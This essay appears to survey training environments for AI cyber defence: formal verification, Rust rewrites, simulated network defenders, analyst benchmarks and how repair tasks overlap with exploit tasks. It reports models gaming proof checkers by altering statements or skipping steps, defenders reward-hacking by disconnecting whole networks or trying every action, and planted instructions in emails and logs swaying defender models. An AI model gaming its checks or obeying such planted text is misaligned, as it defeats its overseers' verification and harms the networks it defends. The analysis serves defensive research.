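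Training environments could also help models learn to install patches. A model might receive a patch and a simulated hospital server, along with the software that depends on it, and the verifier would check that the flaw was gone and everything still worked. But better training won't help a hospital that leaves a scanner unpatched because it can't take the machine out of use for an afternoon.

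## Proving that software lacks a class of flaw

A test shows that a program handles one input correctly, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Formal verification uses a computer to check such a proof. It starts with a specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. Somebody then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small trusted program, the checker, accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, who could be an AI system.

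Few organisations have used formal verification, because it takes far more labour than ordinary programming. AI models can now do much of that labour. The difficulty is shifting to writing a correct specification, because software that is proven to meet a wrong one can still be vulnerable.

### A function that stays inside its array

An array is a row of values in memory. If it holds n values, their positions are numbered from 0 to n − 1. Suppose a function finds the largest value in an array. It takes the value at position 0 as the largest so far and sets a counter, i, to 1. While i is less than n, it compares the value at position i with the largest so far, keeps the larger and adds 1 to i.

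The specification says that the function never reads outside the array. It also has a precondition, which is a requirement on the input, that the array isn't empty. The proof has three steps:

1. The first read is at position 0, which exists because n is at least 1.
2. The counter starts at 1 and only goes up, so it is never negative.
3. The function reads position i only after confirming that i is less than n, so that position exists too.

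This proof covers arrays of every length. If the programmer had written "less than or equal to n", i would equal n on the last pass, and the third step would require n to be less than n. No proof of that exists, so the checker would reject every attempt. A test could easily miss the mistake, because the memory just past the array often holds something harmless.

A proof in Lean spells out steps like these. Two other systems, Dafny and Verus (which checks Rust programs), leave most of the work to an automatic solver and need only hints from the user. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) prefer Lean for AI because the solvers are hard to debug, whereas Lean's explicit steps let a model find the error and try again.

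### Why proofs make good training tasks

A proof checker needs no answer key, since any valid proof will do. It is also fast. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lean takes about 0.2 seconds to process a piece of code once its libraries are loaded.

A sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement, but a model can try to change the statement or skip part of the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, screened for several such tricks, including inserting a command that tells the checker to skip a step and replacing the property to be proved with the word "true". Ganguly and colleagues freeze the statement so that the model can edit only the proof. They also reject skipped steps and any assumption that isn't on a fixed list, and a separate AI agent writes the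 statements so that the prover can't choose easy ones. A computer can enforce all of these rules, which makes a proof checker much harder to game than a set of software tests.

The score is all or nothing, so a model that nearly completes a proof gets the same score as one that makes no progress. Ganguly and colleagues partly address this by also accepting a proof that the statement is false. They suggest using their tasks as training rewards but haven't yet trained a model on them.

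### When the specification is wrong

The specification in the array example would accept a function that reads nothing and always returns 0. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every value in the array usually rules out 0, but still allows numbers larger than any in the array. The specification must also require the result to be one of the values. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a specification that requires only a non-negative result accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7.

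Vempaty and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its answers to a standard set of programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted answers contained no claim about the program's result. For those, Dafny confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% linked the proof to a named specification, though a few of the others may have contained a useful claim in another form.

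The researchers' own system always requires that link. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% on another. Errors in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures. Of the 1,316 programs on the second set that had a full proof and passed the tests, only 535 also passed stricter checks of the specification itself.

Human experts make the same mistakes. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks with specifications written by people. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit it and found 80 of the specifications faulty. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the faulty specifications, the writer had misused Lean's notation, for instance by writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q", and in another 21 the writer had misread the problem.

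Successful proofs often did not expose these faults. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications. Comparing two independently written specifications worked better, but it can also miss faults, because CLEVER's test treats two specifications as equivalent if no program could satisfy either.

VERINA tests its specifications directly. One task is to delete the third value from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The specification must accept 1, 2, 4, 5 and reject wrong answers such as 1, 2, 4 and 2, 2, 4, 5. A typical task has 12 of these negative tests, and at least two members of the research team reviewed each task. Funders who commission proof tasks should insist on this testing and review, even though it is slow.

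### What current models can prove

The scores depend heavily on how much the model has to write. In some benchmarks it receives a program and a specification and writes only the proof. In others it writes the program too. In the hardest, it starts from a description in ordinary language and must also write the specification.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model writes | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
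| VERINA | 189, Lean | Proof | 4.9% (May 2025) | 100% (October 2026) |
| VERINA | Same 189 | Program and proof | 25.4% (September 2025) | 74.6% (August 2026) |
| AlgoVeri | 77, in Dafny, Verus and Lean | Proof (Lean version) | 5–18% (early 2026) | 100% (October 2026) |
| NTP4VC | 600, Lean version | Proof | 3.0% at best (early 2026) | 99.5% (October 2026) |
| CLEVER | 161, Lean | Everything | 1 task (2025) | 59 tasks (May 2026) |
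| VeriContest | 946, Rust | Everything | 5.5% (2026) | 7.8% (November 2026) |
| Vericoding | 12,504, in three languages | Program and proof | None | 82% Dafny, 44% Verus, 27% Lean (September 2025) |

Ganguly and colleagues reported the October 2026 scores, which count a statement as solved if their system proved or refuted it. On CLEVER's proofs alone, the same system solved 113 of the 143 tasks that worked with its version of Lean. The August result comes from *P³* (2026), which has a model plan the program and the proof together. The VeriContest scores cover a subset of 687 problems, and the two systems had different numbers of attempts.

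The low score on CLEVER is mostly due to flaws in the benchmark. Only 78 of its tasks have sound specifications and can be completed, and the best system solved 59 of them, or about 76%.

The vericoding set contains 7,141 specifications in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. A task counted as solved if any of nine models succeeded. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The set includes the VERINA tasks, on which success has since roughly tripled, so the 27% success rate for Lean is probably far below what current models can do.

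Letting a model revise its work also greatly raises its success rate. In *AxDafny* (2026), GPT-5.5 verified 54.6% of a set of Dafny programs in a single attempt and 88.9% when it could keep revising.

Specialised training gave only a brief advantage. Ganguly and colleagues report that a system trained to prove programs correct reached 68.8% on VERINA in March 2026, when general models scored below 20%. Seven months later, their own system solved every task using an Anthropic model with no extra training. Their system is expensive to run, sometimes using more than 300 AI agents on one proof, and they didn't test the model on its own. But a funder who had paid for environments to teach short proofs like these would probably have gained a lead of less than a year.

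Most of these tasks involve a single short function. Larger projects are starting to appear, such as *CompCert4Lean* (2026), which used parallel coding agents to move a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks. The agents had an existing design and proofs to follow, so this was easier than verifying a large program for the first time.

Ganguly and colleagues also built a harder set. They had AI write Rust programs, then translated the programs into Lean and generated 11,533 statements to prove. The proofs must deal with details that textbook exercises omit, such as numbers too large for the memory assigned to them and attempts to access positions outside an array. Given 30 minutes for each statement, their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. The method needs no expert labelling, so making more tasks takes only more computing.

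### Memory-safe languages and The Great Refactor

A programming language can rule out some flaws without anyone writing a proof. In C, the faulty array function would read whatever lay past the end of the array, perhaps a password, whereas in ordinary Rust the program would stop with an error. This is part of Rust's guarantee of memory safety, which means that a program can't read or write memory it shouldn't access. A proof in Lean could also show that the program never stops with that error and always returns the largest value.

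A memory-safe banking program could still send money to the wrong account, because memory safety doesn't ensure that a program does what it should. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its protections in marked sections. The Sovereign Tech Fund's *On Rust, Memory Safety, and Open Source Infrastructure* therefore calls it an oversimplification to say that Rust "protects from memory safety vulnerabilities".

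Even so, the benefit is large. Memory errors account for around 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code, according to IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), which proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code in Rust before 2030. A temporary non-profit would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers, translate them, check that they still behave correctly, and persuade people to switch to the new versions. Memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years as Google moved to safer languages.

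The proposal has a budget of $100 million over five years. Its summary asks the US government for all of it, but its detailed recommendations ask the government for $50–75 million and industry for 30–40% of the total. The full budget works out at $1 per line of code. Wallach (2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, so the plan relies on AI to cut the cost by about 99.9%.

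IFP says human review now limits translation more than the AI does, and it expects about 70% of the money to go to expert staff. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, each would have to handle more than 1,100 lines a working day to meet the target. That seems possible with light supervision but not with careful review of security code. The target may be too ambitious, although securing a tenth as much code could still be worthwhile if the libraries were well chosen.

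IFP expects savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at $4.8 million per incident, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Avoiding one would therefore save about $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion would require avoiding about 74,000 vulnerabilities, or one for every 1,350 lines of code. Avoiding a tenth as many would still save twice the budget.

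The project would mostly apply existing AI models, and IFP expects it to need little basic research. It could still produce useful training tasks, in which the Rust compiler would check memory safety and the original library would supply correct outputs for comparison. But comparing outputs is a form of testing, and IFP admits that even extensive tests may not show that a translation is fully equivalent to the original.

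### The Infinity Project

IFP's *The Infinity Project* has the broader aim of translating all of mathematics into a form that computers can check. It would spend $112.5 million over five years through a contest among mathematics institutes. Experts would translate an initial library by hand, AI would extend it, and the winners would train AI agents on the results. The proposed security benefit is that more general mathematics could help automate software verification, which engineers now do separately for each system.

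According to the proposal, industry is unlikely to do this because mathematics has no direct commercial value and the work needs mathematicians' trust. But companies including Harmonic, Axiom Math and Mistral have since published strong results in formal proof. The case for a complete public library may still hold, but the case for paying to train AI to prove theorems looks much weaker.

The link to security also looks weak. Ganguly and colleagues' system solved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition, but proved only about half of the statements about ordinary Rust programs. The time limit explains some of the difference, but a lack of general mathematical skill doesn't seem to be the main cause. A funder interested in security would probably do better to pay for carefully tested specifications of real libraries. ARIA, a British government research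 agency, already funds work in this area, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes tools to help people and AI write and review specifications together, with software verification as one application.

### Whether proof skills favour defenders

Proof environments should help attackers less than bug-finding environments do. Bug-finding environments train a model to produce inputs that break a program, which attackers need, but attackers have little use for a proof that no such input exists. Defenders can also rewrite a program to make it easier to prove correct, whereas attackers have to take the program as it is.

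The advantage shrinks if training also rewards refutations. To refute the claim that the faulty array function never reads past the end, a model has to show that some array makes it do so. An attacker could use that array. On NTP4VC, 9 of the 597 solved tasks were refutations. A funder could reward only proofs about programs already known to be correct, but would then lose a good way of catching bad specifications. A failed proof can also show an attacker where to look for a flaw.

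Proof environments may also build the general reasoning skills that Toner saw models gain from mathematics and code, and those skills would help with planning an attack or doing AI research. There is little evidence that training on proofs builds them. Ganguly and colleagues found that one general model could prove both mathematical theorems and facts about programs, but that result doesn't show that training on proofs improves anything else.

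## Detecting and containing intruders

Attackers can get into even a fully patched network, for instance by tricking an employee into giving away a password. Defenders then have to notice the intruder and cut off their access without stopping everyone else's work. AI systems can practise this in simulated networks, where the designers know exactly what the attacker did. Defenders of real networks seldom know this much, and well-investigated records of break-ins now seem harder to get than simulators.

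### Training in a simulated network

A typical environment contains about a dozen computers and three kinds of agent, which researchers name by colour. The red agent is the attacker, which breaks into one computer and tries to spread to the important ones. Green agents are ordinary users. The blue agent is the defender and the only one that has to improve. At each step it receives a summary of what the monitoring tools have detected and chooses an action, such as scanning a computer, restoring it from a clean copy or blocking its connections.

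The environment then scores the step. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule in which the defender loses 2 points when an attacker takes over a computer, loses 1 for restoring a computer, and gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone. Training favours whatever earns the most points over the whole episode. These point values largely define good defence, whereas a software patch can be checked with a pass-or-fail test.

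Suppose a network has 10 computers and an episode lasts 100 steps. If nobody intervenes, the intruder takes over one computer at the start and another every 10 steps. The defender loses 2 points per step for each computer the intruder controls and 1 point each time it disconnects a computer. The designer forgot to include a penalty for the time a computer spends offline.

A careful defender lets the intruder hold two computers for 5 steps each, then takes each offline for 5 steps to clean it. The table compares this with two cruder strategies in "computer-steps", where one computer-step is one computer for one step.

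| Strategy | Computer-steps under the intruder's control | Disconnections | Computer-steps offline | Score | Score if each offline computer-step costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 550 | 0 | 0 | −1,100 | −1,100 |
| Careful defence | 10 | 2 | 10 | −22 | −27 |
| Disconnect everything at the start | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | −10 | −510 |

With the original reward, disconnecting everything is the best strategy, and training would reinforce it. A penalty for time offline fixes this. Any penalty between about 0.012 and 108 points makes careful defence the best of the three strategies, so the designer seems to have plenty of room for error.

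The range of suitable charges is narrower for a defender that is still learning. Suppose it lets the intruder have 100 computer-steps, disconnects computers 20 times and keeps them offline for 200 computer-steps. It then does better than both crude strategies only if the charge is between about 0.26 and 4.4 points. With a lower charge it would do better to disconnect everything, and with a higher one it would do better to ignore the intruder. Real computers also differ in importance, and Hicks and colleagues warn against rewards that treat restoring an office computer like restoring an essential server.

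### From CybORG to CASTLE

The best-known simulator is CybORG, which Australia's defence research agency released in 2021. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, contests run by a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Entrants submit a defender. The first two contests used a small company network, the third used a group of drones, and the fourth involved several defenders with limited communication.

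*Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the first winner trained one defender against each of the contest's two active attackers, then trained a third network to choose between the defenders. According to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this system lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the harder attacker. Losing the essential server costs 10 points per step, so the system must hardly ever have lost it. But the attackers followed fixed strategies, and the winner's design relied on knowing both.

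DARPA (2022) announced a more ambitious programme, CASTLE, to build realistic networks and train AI agents to defend them against skilled, persistent attackers. One participant's project page, *DARPA CASTLE*, puts Vanderbilt University's grant at $6.89 million over four years. Vanderbilt built an emulated version of the second CAGE network. It runs real software on virtual machines, whereas a simulator only calculates what would happen.

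Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, paid for four environments, ranging from an abstract simulator to one with real hardware. Hicks and colleagues report that moving a defender from a simulator to the most realistic of these had some success but took a lot of engineering.

### What the simulators lacked

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre reviewed simulators released up to 2023, interviewing 23 experts and examining the code of some environments. The second CAGE network had only 13 computers, 62 observations and 158 possible actions, of which the winning defender considered 36. An AI system that beat experts at the video game Dota 2 could consider about 80,000 actions. A real network quickly exceeds 158 actions, since ten computers with ten programs each and ten settings per program already give 1,000.

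The defenders' neural networks were also tiny. The winner's had 20,938 parameters in total, compared with 159 million for the Dota 2 system. Defenders struggled when the attacker's tactics changed, and nobody had a clear way to add a computer to the defended network after training. CSET found no autonomous defence system in operational use.

CSET advised governments to:

- pay for larger and more realistic simulations, and maintain them;
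- provide shared computing facilities for training and testing;
- help organisations share data about networks and attacks;
- add prize money to the contests;
- guarantee funding for five to ten years, so that small teams could plan ahead.

It also recommended research into which kinds of automation favour defence, including whether defensive agents can be built without also building offensive ones. Its advice on simulators is now more dated than its advice on data, because a language model can already recognise a suspicious login and so doesn't need to learn network defence from scratch in an ever larger simulation.

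The paper by Hicks and colleagues is based on an online workshop in November 2025 with 25 experts from universities, companies and government. In each of three sessions, participants wrote answers to set questions on a shared whiteboard, then discussed them. The organisers looked for recurring themes and invited further contributions afterwards. The resulting guidelines therefore reflect the contributors' experience and don't show how much following each one improves a defender.

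Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. One is how far the simulated machines, users and attackers differ from real ones. The other is how the designer turns the defence problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of a network could still produce a bad defender if the second part is wrong. Their main advice is to:

- start with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its essential structure, and check it against real software before making it larger;
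- vary the attackers, and include users who do odd but harmless things;
- remove "magic" observations, such as a list of infected computers that no real monitoring tool could supply;
- let actions take different amounts of time, because real attackers don't wait for their turn;
- keep rewards simple, and judge the defender by separate measures, such as how often attackers reach each computer.

The last point would have exposed the defender that disconnects everything, as long as one of the separate measures was whether people could still work. Timing is harder to simulate realistically. A skilled intruder may wait months or years before acting, while episodes in the first two CAGE contests lasted at most 100 steps.

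### Environments for language models

Researchers began by putting language models into the existing simulators. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the first use of language models alongside conventional defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge. Newer environments give the model the logs, alerts and emails that a human analyst would read.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) provides 160 training scenarios in which an attacker sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to another computer and tries to take data. The defender has 15 steps to investigate, and can isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. It earns 1 point for each correct containment action and loses half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit. It also earns points for identifying the attack and loses 0.1 points for each step.

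All four models that Barnes tested identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 45%, yet GPT-5.2 earned the higher reward (3.07 compared with 2.37). Ignoring the small penalty per step, an action raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and once the penalties reach their limit, further mistakes of the same kind don't lower the reward. This is a milder version of the fault in the made-up network's reward. Barnes acknowledges that a model can score well by trying everything.

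Barnes also trained a small model in the environment, but it still took a wrong action in 70% of episodes, which he doesn't regard as a clear improvement. Developers should probably correct the weights before spending much on training.

Attackers can also mislead a language model by planting instructions in the text it reads. OpenSec includes such instructions in its emails and logs. Crude commands rarely worked, but instructions that fitted the context influenced the models' actions in 15–25% of episodes. Newer models may resist better, but a defender still has to read the attacker's emails.

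### Tests of analysts' work

In a company's security operations centre, analysts sort through alerts and work out what happened. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested parts of this work with multiple-choice questions. Models from the first half of 2025 or earlier correctly answered 23–34% of 609 questions about malicious software and 43–53% of 588 questions about reports on attackers. Random guessing would have scored below 2%, because an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones.

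Models trained to reason step by step gained much less on these questions than they had in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers hadn't trained them to reason about security analysis. If so, this is evidence of a gap that a funder might fill, though a multiple-choice test is a poor substitute for an investigation. A team at Microsoft also found a bug in the benchmark's scoring code, which Deason and colleagues then corrected.

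More recent models do well when somebody guides the investigation. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions about two fictional incidents that the software company Splunk published in 2017. The models could search the logs, and for 23 questions they received the answers to earlier ones. Kassianik and colleagues then repeated the test without the logs or any other tools.

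| Model | With logs and tools | Without them | Without them or the earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92% | 39% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 77% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 20% | 15% |

Opus 4.8 and Sol could get about half the test's points without looking at the evidence, most likely because the answers have been public for years. Terra and Fable 5 apparently got a much larger share of their points by investigating, although they may just have guessed less often. Scores also varied between runs, and Sol got only 79% in a later one.

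More searching didn't reliably help. Opus 4.8 used 603 tool calls across the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used 4,938 and scored 74%. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score by less than one point. An environment for this work should therefore reward finding the right evidence, not just allow longer attempts.

Models did far worse when they had no questions to guide them. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave them 75,000 to 135,000 log records at a time and asked them to flag the malicious ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of them on average. Even that could be useful, because an analyst may need only one or two suspicious records to begin an investigation. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives the same model an average of 46%, presumably on a different measure. Kumar runs Simbian, a security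 company, so he may benefit if buyers think general models are inadequate. Chona and colleagues built the test as a training environment, so a developer could train a model on it and check whether the model improves.

### Why answer keys are scarce

Companies treat data about their networks and break-ins as private, partly to protect their clients, and governments classify much of theirs. Even when researchers can get the data, somebody has to label the attacks in it. For *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), two researchers mapped how information flowed between programs in each scenario and searched the map for signs of an attack.

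Real records will also contain attacks that nobody noticed. If a company suffered ten intrusions and its investigators found six, a dataset based on their findings would label the other four as normal activity. A verifier using that dataset would penalise a model for finding those four, and would make this mistake more often as the model improved.

Attacks are rare too, so even a low error rate matters. In a log of 100,000 records, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless records raises about 100 false alarms. Some questions also have no agreed answer. Deason and colleagues want to test how well models prioritise incidents, but they expect this to be hard because the right priorities depend on the business.

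Artificial records avoid most of these problems. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) describes 51 days of artificial company data whose designers know which employees are a threat. Chona and colleagues replay recordings of real attack techniques with the times and names changed. Their answer key comes from published detection rules, though, so it may miss malicious activity that the rules don't cover. A model can also learn the quirks of artificial data, and only a test on real incidents would show whether its skill carries over.

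### What governments could supply

Security companies such as Corma and Cloud Range already run simulated networks, so a government would probably add little by commissioning another general-purpose simulator. DARPA promised to publish datasets from CASTLE, but these would come from the programme's own toolkit rather than from real incidents.

A government has its own networks and records of attacks on them, and it can also change the law. CSET suggests adjusting the rules on liability, privacy and competition that discourage companies from sharing data. A government could, for example, protect companies from lawsuits based on the records they share, which a vendor can't do even if it pays for the records.

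Public money could also pay to finish investigations. Once a company's systems are working again, it has little reason to keep paying experts to reconstruct every step the intruder took, but a training dataset needs a complete reconstruction. Investigators should also record harmless events that looked suspicious, so that a model can learn when not to act.

Publishing the results would be risky because logs contain employees' private information and may reveal unfixed weaknesses. CSET raises the possibility of a controlled facility where agents can train and be tested without their developers seeing all the details. It could also keep some incidents permanently secret for testing, which would prevent leaks like those that spoiled the Splunk questions. But it would be an attractive target, and waiting until old weaknesses are fixed would make the data less current.

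A government could start with a small collection of, say, 50 thoroughly investigated incidents, and test models on them before and after training in commercial simulators. If the models improved on these incidents, the simulators would be worth using more widely. If they improved only in simulation, the government would do better to spend its money on more real cases.

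## How far defensive cyber training also trains attackers

A model has to learn how software fails in order to repair it, and attackers can use the same knowledge. How much an environment helps attackers depends on which step it trains. Finding a flaw is the same task for attackers and defenders, but installing a patch is almost entirely defenders' work. No published experiment appears to have measured how much attack skill a model gains from practising repair alone, so funders have to estimate this from indirect evidence.

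### Steps that both sides share

An attacker who wants to use a flaw and an engineer who wants to remove it both start by reading the code, looking for a mistake and checking that it is real. The attacker then works out how to gain something from it, while the engineer changes the code, gets the new version installed, and watches for anyone using the flaw in the meantime.

| Step | What defenders do with it | What attackers do with it | Overlap |
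|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding code | Learn what the program should do | Learn what it actually does | Nearly complete |
| Finding a flaw | Decide what to repair | Decide where to attack | Nearly complete |
| Proving it is real | Convince maintainers and test patches | Get a starting point for an attack | Large |
| Building an exploit | Judge how serious the flaw is | Break in | Large, but attackers need it far more |
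| Repairing the flaw | Remove it | Read the published patch to see where the flaw was | Small |
| Installing the repair | Protect users | Look for those who haven't installed it | Very small |
| Detecting an attack | Notice and expel the intruder | Learn what to avoid doing | Partial |

The overlap ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured the overlap. For detection, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs the defender's ability to spot threats with the attacker's ability to stay hidden. An attacker can use a model that predicts which logins raise an alarm to find ones that don't.

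The line between proving a flaw and exploiting it matters most for repair environments. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests that could help either attackers or defenders, separates three kinds of output. A security analysis explains what the flaw is and what causes it. A proof of concept triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. An exploit uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as unauthorised access. A proof of concept that only crashes a program usually gives an attacker little if the program is on somebody's laptop, but it can be a serious attack on a server that a hospital depends on. Public code repositories also use the terms "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a funder can't rely on a dataset's labels.

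*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) examined 113 AI systems built for security work and classed 60 of them (53%) as directly offensive or useful to both attackers and defenders. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) sorts sentences in a model's training text into hands-on attack operations and conceptual or defensive discussion, then marks the documents that lean towards attack. Training tasks are harder to sort than sentences, because a single repair task may involve every step from reading the code to testing a fix.

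### A repair task holds most of an attack task

To check a patch, a verifier usually has to try the attack that the patch should prevent. In the image-file example, the verifier keeps a malicious image and feeds it to the repaired program. Anyone who builds repair tasks this way also collects a working trigger for each one.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, show how closely the two kinds of task are related. They set up 25 real open-source systems containing 40 flaws, for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. For each flaw, the researchers wrote an exploit, a check that the exploit had succeeded, a patch, and tests that the system still worked normally. They then made three tasks from these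 materials:

- In Detect, the AI agent receives the system with no description of the flaw and must find and exploit one. Its exploit should work on the current version and fail on a patched one.
- In Exploit, the agent receives a description of the flaw and must use it to achieve a specified result.
- In Patch, the agent receives a description and must change the code so that the researchers' exploit fails and the normal tests still pass.

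The researchers' patch helps to score the attack tasks, and their exploit helps to score the repair task. A developer who has the materials for one kind of task therefore has most of the materials for the other.

Newer attack benchmarks also start from materials used to repair flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two. ExploitBench gives a model the official patch for each flaw, and ExploitGym gives it an input that triggers the flaw. In both, the model must build a working exploit.

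Removing the triggers from a published dataset would offer limited protection, because AI can often recreate them. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) describes a system that used public descriptions of flaws to produce working triggers for 54.3% of the flaws it tried from the PatchEval repair benchmark.

The flaws in such datasets already have patches, so the triggers directly threaten only people who haven't installed the patches. The bigger concern is that a model could learn a general skill at triggering flaws from thousands of examples. A funder can lower this risk by choosing a verifier that needs less attack material. A check for crashes needs only a trigger, whereas BountyBench's verifiers contain complete exploits. Comparing the program's behaviour before and after a patch, or checking a proof, may not require a trigger.

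### What BountyBench found

Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested eight agents in 2025, giving each up to three attempts per task. Three were commercial coding products with their own tools for reading and editing files. The other five could only type commands into a terminal.

| Agent and model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
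| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Plain agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Plain agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Plain agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Plain agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The commercial products were much better at patching flaws than at exploiting them, and the underlying models don't explain the difference. With the plain agent, o3 patched 35% of the flaws and exploited 37.5%. In Codex CLI, the same model patched 90% and exploited 47.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at patching in Claude Code than with the plain agent but worse at exploiting, although its settings differed slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for editing code help with patches and may needlessly complicate an exploit. If so, a funder could help defenders by paying for better patching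 tools, without training a model.

Among the five plain agents, the models that were better at attack were usually better at repair too. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.8, compared with about 0.1 across all eight agents. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if both skills depend on the same general ability.

The gap between repair and attack is probably smaller than the table suggests. Codex CLI refused to continue 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, which may have lowered its exploit scores. An attacker could choose a model that doesn't refuse. The patch scores may also be too high, because a patch had to stop only one known exploit, and Le, Shi and Xing found that many patches that stop a crash fail stricter tests. Each flaw in BountyBench is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in scores mean little.

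The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for BountyBench, so philanthropic money has already funded a collection that serves both attackers and defenders. Zhang and colleagues defend releasing it, arguing that it adds little risk beyond existing public work, that regulators need evidence, and that other researchers must be able to repeat the tests. They add that the patching tasks favour defenders. The argument about added risk is reasonable for 40 known flaws but would be weaker for thousands of tasks designed for training.

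### Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 for defence

*Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a small team trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 for defence, working on its ability to find flaws in code, patch them, and test simulated networks for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. But CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as listing "basic penetration testing", which means attacking a system with the owner's permission, among the skills it focused on.

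Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much higher than earlier models on tests of skills that attackers and defenders share. On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, it solved 76.5% with ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. On CyberGym, which asks a model to trigger known flaws, it succeeded on 28.9% with a budget of $2 per flaw and on 66.7% with 30 attempts at each, costing about $45. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of projects in a single attempt, compared with about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

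These results don't show how much of the gain came from the defensive training. Sonnet 4.5 was also better in general, and Anthropic doesn't compare it with a version trained without the security work. The published tests also don't measure advanced exploitation or malware writing separately, so they can't show whether Anthropic limited those skills by not targeting them in training. The scores do show that a developer can leave exploitation out of its training targets and still release a model that is much better at work attackers need.

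Anthropic's test of patching was less informative because Sonnet 4.5 judged its own patches by comparing them with human-written ones, which can miss good repairs. It rated 15% as equivalent.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's skill came from

Six months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train it for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

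The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost never built a working exploit by itself. Anthropic asked it to exploit Firefox flaws that it had found and Mozilla had since patched. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. On ExploitGym's 898 flaws, with some of the usual protections switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 in the intended way within two hours and Mythos Preview exploited 157.

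Finding flaws and exploiting them are therefore partly separate skills. Every model tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards a full exploit (Cheng et al.). For a time, AI was more useful for repair than for attack. But Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so a funder shouldn't count on that advantage lasting.

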